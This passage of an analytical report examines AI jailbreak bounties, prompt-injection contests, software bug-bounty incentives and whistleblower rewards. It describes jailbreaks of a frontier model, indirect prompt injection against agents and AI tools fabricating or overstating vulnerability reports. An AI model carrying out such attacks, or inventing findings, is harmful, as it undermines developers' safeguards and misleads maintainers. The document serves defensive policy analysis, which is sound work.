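Suppose participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 0.003, or one jailbreak per 333 hours. Finding none therefore rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. This upper bound is about three divided by the number of hours, so it is only as accurate as the estimate of the hours.

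The Fable 5 bounty's result can reasonably fit a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 333 hours, but the true rate could be far lower. As a rough comparison, the February 2025 challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 1,000-hour test would find nothing 76% of the time, so the Fable 5 bounty would probably have found nothing even if its safeguards had been no stronger than those broken in 2025. The 2024 bounty, with its 4,720 hours, would also have had a 28% chance of finding nothing at that rate, so the 2025 challenge could have succeeded where the 2024 bounty failed even if the safeguard had not become weaker.

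After launch, far more people can attack a model. If 2,000 people spend five hours each on it, their 10,000 hours would produce about three universal jailbreaks at the 2025 rate and about 30 at the upper bound. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one per 10,000 hours, a developer would need 30,000 hours of attempts without a universal jailbreak. At $100 an hour, this would cost $3 million. A large AI company could afford that but might not find enough skilled people.

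The bound applies to the average hour, so differences in skill weaken it. If only 50 of the 1,000 hours came from people with a realistic chance of success, the bound for those people is one jailbreak per 17 hours. An expert could then expect to break the safeguard within a few days, but the bounty would probably still have found nothing if few such experts took part. Organisers can't easily correct for this because they don't know in advance who is good. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

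The discovery rate also changes over time. Attackers build on partial successes, as the UK institute's testers did, so they may be more likely to find a flaw in the fortieth hour than in the first. A newly published technique could then cut months of work to an afternoon, and a test that ended in early June doesn't cover methods that people invented in July.

Before launch, a jailbreak of Fable 5 was worth a bounty payment. Once the model was on sale, a jailbreak could also be worth money to criminals or bring its finder public attention, so someone with a promising idea had a reason to stay out of the bounty and wait.

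The test still gave useful evidence that an ordinary participant was unlikely to break the safeguards broadly in a day or two. Anthropic had set a similar target of holding out for several days against top experts. But the calculation covers only universal jailbreaks, and the report that led to Fable 5 being taken offline concerned a narrow one.

### From launch to shutdown

Soon after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced having "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots as evidence. Anthropic disputed this, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported. The company found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It argued that Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but had not got past the separate filters that guard against the worst uses. Under the bounty's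 rules this would not have counted as a success, because Pliny had not completed an offensive task, though it would have looked like one to a casual reader of the screenshots.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon called US officials about a report by its own researchers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had a financial reason to want Fable 5 to succeed.

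The two sides gave different accounts of Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., nobody could use Fable 5.

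Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. It objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases if the same standard were applied to everyone. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

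### How serious was the Amazon report?

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, to review the report. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

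According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but fixed it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and argued that Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at repairing software.

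In Anthropic's tests, weaker models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one attack demonstrated in the report.

This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique. Known and planted flaws let researchers check the answers, but many of them are easy to find. The important question is whether the same request would have led Fable 5 to reveal flaws that no other available model could find. A tester could answer it by trying the technique on code with much harder flaws. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but its public account does not describe such a test.

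Anthropic reported that its new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. As Moussouris had warned, the filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and judged both very strong, according to Anthropic. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Fable 5 returned on July 1, the day after the controls ended and nearly three weeks after its suspension.

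### What an agreed grade would have changed

With a shared way of grading reports, Amazon could have told officials how serious its finding was as well as what it had found. Anthropic's draft severity scale would have required Amazon to first compare the jailbreak with existing tools. That comparison need not take long, since Anthropic had already confirmed by the evening of June 12 that GPT-5.5 could do what the report showed. If Amazon had run the same comparison before calling Washington, the officials would have learned on Thursday evening that weaker models could do what its examples showed.

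The parties could also have agreed beforehand to let a report's severity grade determine the response. A low-severity report might have given the developer two weeks to fix the problem, while a critical one would have required it to suspend access at once. The argument on Friday would then have been about a score, which a third party could check. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have been a natural choice, since it later tested the safeguards.

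The scale would have needed a rule for techniques that no one had yet tried on harder flaws. Amazon's examples deserved a low grade, but the technique itself deserved a provisional one until someone had run that test. Grading only the examples in a report would reward developers for not testing further, while assuming the worst would allow a powerful model to be shut down over any minor bypass.

The government might also have acted whatever grade the jailbreak received. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they were less capable than the Mythos models. On that view, the model's capabilities mattered more than the jailbreak's severity. Officials who doubted that Anthropic took the risk seriously would have had little reason to trust a scale that Anthropic wrote.

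### Gray Swan's contests

Unlike a bounty that finds nothing, Gray Swan's contests can show how attacks spread between models, because they have produced thousands of successful attacks. In its contest from March 8 to April 6, 2025, participants attacked agents built on 22 models. The agents used simulated tools in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, an attacker tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI judges assessed each entry quickly, and participants could appeal to human experts.

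Participants succeeded against every model. Attacks hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page or a log file, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The 62,000 successful attacks cost less than $3 each in prize money. They represent far fewer distinct ideas, because the prizes rewarded the total number of successes as well as speed and being first, which encouraged people to repeat what worked.

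Gray Swan and its partners then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attempt made a model misbehave in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and most models failed in nearly all of them within 10 to 100 attempts. The selection inflates these rates because every attack had already succeeded at least once. But the attacks also worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, neither of which had been in the contest. With only small changes, one template succeeded in 58% of scenarios on one Google model and 33% on models from Cohere and Meta.

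Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. Competitors can therefore use a report about one company's best-defended model as a warning, if somebody shares it with them. Sharing is easier in a contest with several sponsors than in a private bounty whose participants must keep quiet. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack, so developers could not assume that the problem would disappear as models improved.

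The later contest covered only planted instructions and tested 13 models, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family and OpenAI's GPT-5 family. About 3% of chats led to a successful attack. This rate is not comparable with the 2025 session rates because the scenarios and counting method were different. Gray Swan now runs such contests regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026, and others in April, June, July and August.

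On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its platform with a $300,000 contest, its largest yet, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. Participants again planted instructions for agents to find, and new scenarios appeared each week until November 2. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that some models in the first contest, in 2024, were broken within minutes, and that clever participants could usually break even the best-defended ones within about a day. Attacks on agents now take much more technical skill. Fredrikson said that fewer people are both able and willing to do the work, and that the company's community of about 15,000 would be shrinking without its efforts to keep people interested. Those efforts include beginners' challenges and training certificates on the new platform.

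### Contests and standing bounties as early warning

The main advantage of a contest is that the organiser knows how many people tried. That number was missing for OpenAI's six rewarded safety reports. Contests also give every participant the same tasks, so a developer can compare models. For example, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

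The fixed tasks are also a weakness, because they cover only dangers the organiser has already thought of. Amazon's researchers found a gap between a request that Fable 5 refused and one it accepted, and neither was among the bounty's hacking tasks. A standing bounty with a broad scope can pay for such unexpected findings. So can a contest with a prize for findings outside its scenarios, though somebody would have to judge those by hand.

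A contest also stops when its organiser chooses. Anthropic's figures for the Fable 5 bounty ran to June 5, and within a week of that date both Pliny and Amazon had produced something the company had to answer. Anthropic lists continuous assessment and a single legitimate channel for reporting public jailbreaks among the aims of its standing programme. But that programme covered biology, and Anthropic opened its channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 only after the shutdown.

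Retesting old techniques can reveal weaknesses in a new model as soon as it appears. 0DIN keeps a catalogue of the techniques it has bought and tries them on each release. In *One jailbreak made headlines*, 0DIN says it had found eleven that worked on Fable 5 before the Amazon finding became public. Many of 0DIN's cheaper purchases only get a model to say something it should refuse, so the eleven may have been no more serious than Pliny's screenshots. But retesting is quick, and a developer with a similar catalogue could do it before launch.

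Someone who finds a jailbreak during a contest has to submit it before the deadline or lose the prize, but someone who finds one between contests has a reason to save it for the next round. This is easy to plan when contests are held on a regular schedule. A standing bounty that pays about as much as a contest would remove most of the reason to wait.

Both kinds of programme pay badly for the rarest discoveries. At the 2025 rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, Anthropic's $35,000 reward works out at about $9.50 an hour, and most participants would earn nothing. Testers may reasonably give up on a strong safeguard, and the developer could then mistake their absence for evidence that the safeguard is secure. Anthropic dealt with this in the private Fable 5 bounty by continuing it as hourly paid work, so testers earned money even when they found nothing.

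## What the records of software bounty programmes show

AI developers have published too little about their bounties to show whether higher rewards would keep skilled testers searching. Google has much better records for ordinary software flaws. In July 2024 it raised the top reward in its main bounty from $31,337 to $101,010, after more than ten years with little change. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared what researchers reported before and after the increase. They did the study at Google, using internal data that outsiders cannot check.

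### Before and after Google's increase

Wang and colleagues counted the distinct vulnerabilities that Google confirmed from reports made between January 2023 and December 2024, eighteen months before the reward increase and six months after it. The data cover 957 bugs from 487 researchers. For comparison, they used two Google programmes that kept their old reward tables, one for abuse of Google's products and one for its open-source software. These had 367 bugs from 199 researchers, very few of whom also took part in the main programme. The study stops at the end of 2024 because AI tools for finding bugs spread in 2025 and other companies raised their rewards.

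Google received an average of 35.4 bugs a month before the reward increase and 48.3 after it, a rise of about 37%. The comparison programmes rose by 11%, which could easily be chance. But steady growth can look like an effect of the reward in a before-and-after comparison. If the count had grown by one bug each month throughout, the average for the last six months would have been 12 higher than for the first eighteen, close to the observed difference of 13.

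A regression discontinuity design addresses this problem by testing for a sudden jump. The researchers fitted one line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts from July onwards, then measured the gap between the two lines at July. Steady growth would leave no gap. The gap was about 10 more bugs a month, with a 95% interval from 8 fewer to 28 more, which is not firm evidence that the reward increased the total. The method can also miss a real effect, because someone who starts looking for a serious flaw in July may not find one until the autumn.

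In October 2024, Google also opened a separate bounty for its cloud products, with similar rewards. The publicity may have attracted reports. When Wang and colleagues left out cloud bugs, which had made up about 40% of the main programme, the overall increase disappeared. They suggest a large grant may have contributed, since it drew some of the best researchers away from their usual work that December.

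The evidence is stronger for the most valuable bugs. Google's reviewers separately rate the importance of each bug's target and the severity of the attack, and they also mark reports of exceptional quality. A bug can therefore count in more than one row of this table.

| Type of bug | Bugs a month, before and after | Change in number | Change in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
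| All | 35.4 to 48.3 | +37% | +177% | 0.21 (0.09–0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 to 15.3 | +55% | +230% | 0.24 (0.08–0.58) |
| Exceptional reports | 1.5 to 4.7 | +211% | +157% | 1.34 (0.36–5.39) |
| Highest-impact targets | About 0.3 to 3.3 | About +900% | About +124% | 7.24 (2.20–32.44) |

An elasticity of 0.24 means that each 10% rise in the average payment went with 2.4% more bugs. For exceptional reports the figure was about 13%, and for the highest-impact targets about 72%. The share of bugs found in Google's ordinary applications fell by about half, so some researchers probably switched to more important targets.

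The estimate for the highest-impact targets is uncertain because very few of these bugs were reported before the reward increased. Wang and colleagues report three more of them a month and a roughly sevenfold rise in their share of all bugs, which implies about 6 in the eighteen months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after. Three more bugs in the first period would have cut the elasticity to about 4.6, and three fewer would have raised it to about 15. The data support a sharp rise in the number of these bugs, but not a prediction that doubling the reward again would bring eight times as many. The regression discontinuity showed a jump of 2.3 a month for these targets, which would be unlikely if the reward had no effect (p = 0.028). The comparison programmes showed no significant rise in valuable bugs.

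The elasticities also depend on what Google actually paid, and that depends partly on the bugs it received. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% although the reward tables stayed the same. Better bugs raise the average payment, and this makes the elasticity for all bugs look lower than the response to the published rewards.

Low elasticities make extra bugs expensive. The monthly averages imply that Google's spending on rewards rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000 a month. If the higher rewards brought in all 13 additional bugs a month, each cost about $11,500, nearly three times the average payment. Most of the extra money went to people who would have reported anyway. This may still be worth the cost to Google if a single flaw could expose millions of accounts, but a company with less to lose might prefer to raise only its top rewards, as Google largely did.

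### A few productive newcomers

The number of people reporting to Google for the first time stayed about the same after the increase. Wang and colleagues counted the bugs each newcomer found in their first six months. Most found none, both before and after. After July 2024, however, a small group did much better than earlier newcomers, finding more bugs overall and more in the most valuable categories. The result did not depend on one exceptional person.

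Experienced participants also contributed, finding a larger share of the exceptional and highest-impact bugs after the increase. They could probably have found such bugs earlier, but easier targets had paid better for their time.

Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professional researchers from incidental ones. Professionals earn much of their income from bounties and choose targets by how much they pay. Incidental researchers come across a bug while using a product. They need enough money to make reporting it worthwhile, but a larger reward does not lead them to more bugs. Since most researchers are incidental, tripling the reward could improve the best reports without attracting many more people.

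A bounty for jailbreaks should draw a similar response if professionals do most of the work, which seems likely for universal jailbreaks. Even one newcomer who finds such a jailbreak is valuable to the developer, which is a reason to let people without a track record take part, though most of them may contribute nothing.

The productive newcomers may have come from other companies' bounties. None of the most productive had moved from another Google programme, but Wang and colleagues had no data on what they did outside Google. If Google attracted them from a competitor, the competitor lost part of what Google gained, and the same could be true of OpenAI's increase in November 2026.

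It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. The total number of bugs kept growing until at least September 2025, but the exceptional and highest-impact ones tapered off later that year. Researchers may have found many of the easier ones in the first months. In that case the increase partly brought discoveries forward, which is useful for early warning but inflates estimates of what the reward buys each year. Google's own engineers might also have found some of the bugs without a bounty.

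The study counts only confirmed bugs, and most reports to Google do not lead to one. It does not measure how many more worthless reports the higher rewards attracted. This omission was minor in 2024, because a person had to spend time writing even a bad report.

### Worthless reports at curl

A small team maintains curl, a free program for transferring data over networks. Curl has perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. The project paid for reports of security flaws through HackerOne from April 2019 until January 31, 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), its founder, Daniel Stenberg, called ending the bounty an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

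About 15% of reports to curl had traditionally described real vulnerabilities. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), this fell to 5% in 2025, while the number of reports reached a record. At that rate, the team reads twenty reports for every real vulnerability, up from about seven. Many of the invalid reports described flaws that an AI model had made up, but a maintainer still had to check the code to find that out.

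Stenberg tried several less drastic remedies before the project stopped paying bounties. According to the Linux news site LWN, he required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming had some effect, but not enough. The project's documentation, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, states that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to invent problems in bad faith.

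Worthless reports almost disappeared. In April, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the share of real vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%, and that many of the other reports described genuine bugs with no security impact. People kept sending reports after curl stopped paying, at about double the 2025 rate.

But AI tools improved at the same time, so the end of the bounty may not be the only cause of the improvement. Stenberg asked around informally, and people from more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were also getting more and better reports. However, Google was still paying for open-source flaws in October 2026 and still found the vast majority of automated submissions invalid. This suggests that money continued to attract bad reports after the tools had improved, although Google's programme covers many projects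 and is a more obvious target than curl.

Curl's experience also shows that some valuable warnings do not depend on a reward. In October 2026 the project announced that its next release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one rated high in severity, its first in three years. Somebody reported that flaw even though curl paid nothing. Curl may be unusual because it is famous, so finding a flaw in it brings recognition and may help a company advertise its AI tools. Finding a flaw in an obscure company's payroll system would bring much less recognition or publicity.

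### Valid reports that arrive too fast

The improvement in quality created a different problem for curl, the number of reports. Stenberg told the project's mailing list that it had received 18 security reports in one day in May 2026. Two years earlier, that would have been two months' worth. Later that month, in *The pressure* (2026), he put the average at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Halfway through the release cycle, the team had already confirmed a record twelve vulnerabilities.

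The maintainers check each report's claim and assess its importance. If the vulnerability is real, they also have to write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared and write an advisory for users. Hallucinated reports took less time because the team could close them once it had disproved the claim. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days handling reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours.

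Better AI tools reduce the work of finding flaws much more than the work of judging them. In May someone used Anthropic's Mythos model to scan curl's code on the project's behalf. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low in severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg has since written that AI tools often produce good demonstrations of a flaw but still struggle to tell a bug from a vulnerability.

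In July 2026 curl accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg later wrote that the maintainers felt relieved within days and caught up on other work. One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it. He knew of no emergency during the month, but said it was too early to tell whether attackers had gained anything. He also expected some of the July reports to arrive together in August, many of them duplicates. The break was probably reasonable for unpaid or overworked maintainers, but a flaw found on July 1 could have gone unreported for a month while attackers used the same AI tools to look for it.

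Funds that pay on behalf of many projects have met the same problem. The Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for flaws in widely used open-source software, suspended its rewards in spring 2026. HackerOne said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted", according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a platform for running web applications, relied on the fund and stopped paying for reports, though it still accepts them. Anyone who sets up an independent fund for AI jailbreaks can expect a similar backlog of known, unfixed jailbreaks if the fund succeeds in buying discoveries but leaves the repairs to developers.

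### New rules at GitHub and Google

GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept its bounty but made it harder to earn money from weak reports. In a 2026 post, *raising the bar*, the company told researchers that it would require a working demonstration of an attack and its consequences. It welcomes the use of AI tools if a person has checked the result. It now sends branded merchandise instead of cash for findings that lead to a fix but pose no significant risk.

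Two months later, the company's queue was still growing. In another post, GitHub (2026) announced separate reward scales for the public and for an invitation-only group, starting on July 27.

| Severity | Public reward | Invitation-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) calculated that GitHub's public rewards fell by at least half at every level. A critical flaw previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more. GitHub also limits newcomers to four reports until they show a good record on HackerOne.

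Google's results suggest that GitHub may benefit from directing most of its money to experienced researchers, as it now does, because such researchers found many of Google's best bugs after the 2024 increase. But Google's improvement also came from a few excellent newcomers, and GitHub has cut the rewards it first offers newcomers. It limits the damage by admitting anyone to the higher scale after one critical finding, two high ones, four medium ones or seven low ones. A talented newcomer therefore loses perhaps $20,000 on a first critical flaw and gets the full reward from then on. The seven-low route is less well designed because it encourages people to file minor findings, which pay only $1,750 in total but give access to rewards up to four times as large.

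GitHub's rules also exclude many attacks that matter for AI agents. If a user gives an AI tool a file containing hidden instructions, GitHub generally holds the user responsible for the outcome, because the user chose to trust the file. OpenAI would pay for reports of some attacks of this kind. The exclusion saves GitHub work, but it gives researchers little reason to tell GitHub about new ways to hide such instructions.

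In March 2026 Google announced that its open-source programme would require better proof, such as a reproduction in its automated testing system, because many AI-generated reports described flaws that nobody could trigger or that hardly mattered. Google's statement sets a standard of proof, although CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), which quotes it, presents it as a ban on AI-generated reports. That spring Google also cut rewards for its Chrome browser and raised the maximum for Android to $1.5 million. Paganini's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) describes this as a shift towards serious flaws that AI tools are less likely to find.

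The new standard did not solve the problem, and on October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products. The company said that automated submissions had risen significantly and that "the vast majority" were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google has not published the numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how many valid reports it is giving up. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

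The freeze is narrower than some headlines implied. Poireault notes that Google still takes open-source reports about its supply chain, which cover ways an attacker could tamper with software before users receive it. Under an earlier version of Google's rules, these reports paid the most, up to $31,337, compared with at most $7,500 for a product flaw. Google probably kept this part of the programme because a missed warning there could do the most damage. Wang and colleagues had used the frozen programme as one of their two comparisons because so little about it was changing.

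### What cheap reports do to a reward

The higher rewards of 2024 and the closures of 2026 are compatible. Google's increase gave skilled people a reason to look for harder flaws, and it probably still does. But producing a plausible false report has since become almost effortless.

Suppose that inventing a convincing report once took five hours, which the writer valued at $20 an hour. With a reward of $1,000, this was worth doing only if the chance of fooling the reviewers exceeded 10%. If an AI tool writes the report for $1, the chance needs to exceed only 0.1%. Cutting the reward to $250 raises that threshold only to 0.4%, so it does little to keep fake reports out, and it reduces what honest researchers earn.

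Limiting the number of reports each person can send works better than lowering rewards. At a reward of $250 and a success rate of 0.5%, someone who sends a thousand reports makes an average profit of $250, while someone who can send only four makes $1. GitHub's limit will therefore probably reduce spam more than its lower rewards, as long as people cannot easily open new accounts. A deposit has a similar effect because it makes bad reports cost money again, as in the model by Oyama and colleagues.

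Requiring proof also helps, though AI tools can produce bad proof. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of bug reports in open-source projects, found that reports written with AI were more complete but not necessarily more valid. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers, the steps or code meant to trigger a bug, compared with 5.1% of others. But a machine can run most reproducers before a person looks at them. Developers can test submitted jailbreaks the same way, so a public jailbreak bounty is more practical than the troubles at curl and Google might suggest.

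### Tips that nobody can rerun

A tip about a person has no reproducer, the test case that lets others confirm a software bug. An AI model could write a thousand of these tips in an afternoon, using real employees' names and job titles from a professional networking site. Investigating them all would cost $5 million, at the $5,000 per investigation assumed earlier, and would put a thousand innocent people under suspicion.

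Investigators can no longer use good writing to filter tips, and a clumsy message from a frightened co-worker may deserve more attention than a polished one. Bug reviewers used to treat a clear, well-organised report as a sign of careful work, but *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) argues that the hard part now is checking whether a well-structured report is true. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) predicts that reviewers will rely more on reproducing the evidence, which investigators cannot do with a tip about a colleague.

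The danger is greatest for a public fund with a large reward. Coinbase's $20 million reward was open to anyone who could send an email. A fund open only to employees and contractors is much safer, because the company knows who they are and how many there are. An employee who invents an accusation risks losing their job and cannot report again under another name.

Anonymous tips weaken this protection, but some honest witnesses will not report without anonymity. A company could use an outside service to give each employee two anonymous codes a year, each good for one tip. The service would confirm that the tip came from an employee without revealing which one. This would limit spam in the same way as GitHub's four reports, although employees would have to trust the service to keep their names from the company.

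Security staff can check some parts of a tip even if they can't verify all of it. The fund could first ask for a fact that its staff can compare with records, such as when and at which desk a colleague photographed a screen. If the building's records show that the colleague was on holiday that day, staff can set the tip aside in minutes without questioning anyone. An invented tip from outside would usually fail this test. A malicious co-worker who knows the colleague's schedule could pass it, so a match should lead to a discreet check of access logs, not an accusation. The fund should accept honest tips that lack such details, but pay for them only if other evidence turns up.

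The size of the reward probably matters less for these tips than it did for Google's best bugs. Most co-workers who notice a theft resemble Google's incidental researchers in that they come across it during their ordinary work, and a higher payment cannot make them see more. The reward only has to be large enough to persuade them to report what they saw, despite the risk of retaliation or of being wrong about a colleague. Those risks can be a far stronger deterrent than the hour it takes to write up a bug. Once the reward is large enough to overcome them, tripling it would mostly mean paying more for the same tips and attracting people with nothing to report.

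A fund could also receive more true tips than it can handle. Employees might use AI tools to search shared documents and messages for signs of carelessness, and many of the results would be accurate but trivial. Curl could close its inbox for a month because most of its flaws would still be there when it reopened, but an employee copying model weights may finish within days. A fund therefore needs enough investigators to look at every credible tip quickly, and it should hire them before it raises the reward.

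## Experiments and case studies on paying whistleblowers

In theory, a reward that outweighs a witness's fears should bring in more tips. Researchers have tested this in laboratories, where they can count both the people who report and those who stay silent. They have also studied real whistleblowers, who have much more to lose, but records of these cases rarely include the colleagues who stayed silent. Most of this research concerns people who report a boss or an employer, so it applies less directly to tips about a colleague who steals.

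### Reporting a manager who breaks the law

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran an experiment with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some formed firms of one manager and two employees, and did tasks together that built some loyalty. The manager could then double the firm's shared fund by "breaking the law", which took money from six other participants who played the public. The employees received part of the fund, so they profited from the crime.

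Each employee decided in advance whether to report the manager if the manager broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In half of the treatments, whistleblowers received $5, for a net gain of $2.50. The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the crime cost it money and whether members of the public could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face.

| Situation | Willing to report, no reward | Willing to report, $5 reward |
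|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss, no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its loss, faces | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its loss, no faces | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of its loss, faces | 18% | 57% |

The reward raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four situations. Each percentage is based on only 20 to 34 employees, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

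In the remaining situation the reward made no difference, which may be a sign of crowding out. Employees who knew that the public was aware of its loss may have wanted to help for moral reasons, and payment may have weakened that motive. Butler and colleagues are only speculating here, because they did not design the experiment to test this. They had expected a different kind of crowding out, in which paid people would care less about public approval, but found no sign of it. When the public knew about its loss, the faces increased reporting only when there was also a reward.

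### How large the reward has to be

*Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) compared rewards of different sizes with fines and simple instructions. The 505 participants were put in groups of five, and each person received 100 points, worth €5. One member could change the division so that this member and a second had 120 points each, a third had 60 and the other two still had 100. One of the two unaffected members did not know about the change. The other members could pay 6 points, or 30 cents, to tell this person, who could then take points from the wrongdoer.

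| Incentive to report | Gained from the switch | Unaffected | Lost from the switch | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 18% | 71% | 33% |
| Instruction to report, no penalty | 47% | 41% | 76% | 55% |
| Reward of 10 points | 44% | 88% | 100% | 77% |
| Reward of 50 points | 78% | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| Fine of 10 points for silence | 87% | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| Fine of 50 points for silence | 94% | 89% | 100% | 94% |

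A reward of 50 cents raised reporting among unaffected people from 18% to 88%. A reward five times as large raised overall reporting from 77% to 89%, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger reward may have had a larger effect on people who had profited from the misconduct, but the evidence for this is weak.

Most co-workers neither gain nor lose when a colleague steals from their employer, so they most resemble the experiment's unaffected group. For them, a modest reward may work about as well as a large one if it exceeds what they lose by reporting. Participants who reported lost 30 cents in the laboratory, but an employee could lose a career, so the experiment doesn't show how large a real reward should be. Schmolke and Utikal also describe Stikeleather's laboratory experiment on corporate theft, in which rewards increased reporting but better-paid participants were already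 more willing to report. An employer would then gain less from offering rewards to well-paid engineers than to support agents on $600 a month.

The instruction to report raised reporting from 33% to 55%, even though it carried no penalty. A company can write such a duty into its employment contracts at almost no cost. Fines for silence worked better, but the company has to find out who kept silent. Fines could also give a witness who has already hesitated for a month a reason never to report.

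In a second experiment with 364 participants and no rewards, Schmolke and Utikal varied how the misconduct affected the person receiving the report. Among people who had lost money, 76% were willing to report to someone who had also lost, compared with 41% when that person had gained. This suggests that employees may be more willing to tell their company about thieves, since the company is a victim too, than about misconduct from which it profits.

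### Being paid to harm a colleague

In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of Afghanistan's Ministry of Education to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. Some were offered money for reporting an absence, and some were given examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face. Fiorin found that rewards can make people less willing to report, because they may dislike being paid to harm others.

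This is the strongest evidence of crowding out that applies to a fund paying for tips about co-workers. An AI engineer's position differs greatly from an Afghan official's, and stealing model weights is far more serious than missing work. But the engineer may also share an office with the person accused and know that a report could send that person to prison. This strengthens the case for rewarding reports of outside recruiters.

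A company could also offer rewards that benefit someone other than the reporter. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that these "prosocial" rewards made people more willing to report and motivated them no less than cash, even though cash would have left the whistleblowers personally better off. They also found weak evidence that the rewards worked by making whistleblowing seem more moral. A fund could let each reporter keep the money or give it to charity, at no extra cost to the company.

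### Rewards for people who took part

The people who know most about a bribe are usually those who paid or accepted it. Abbink and Wu (2017), in *Reward self-reporting to deter corruption*, tested rewards for confessing in an experiment where a client could bribe an official for a corrupt favour. Far fewer bribes were paid when both could report the bribe and collect a reward, but the reward did not significantly deter bribery when only one of them could.

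A fund that pays bribed employees but not the criminal organisers who recruited them resembles the one-sided rule, so it may not prevent many bribes. It could still expose bribes after they happen. Extending the rewards to organisers would mean paying people who bribe employees for a living, and an organiser might recruit a few employees just to report them for a $20 million reward.

*Reward Self-Reporting to Deter Corruption* (Wu and Abbink, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, also reported that rewards were a strong deterrent when the two parties did not expect to meet again, but a weak one when they did. A support agent in Indore who sells photographs of accounts to the same buyer every week expects to deal with that buyer again, and both would lose income if either informed.

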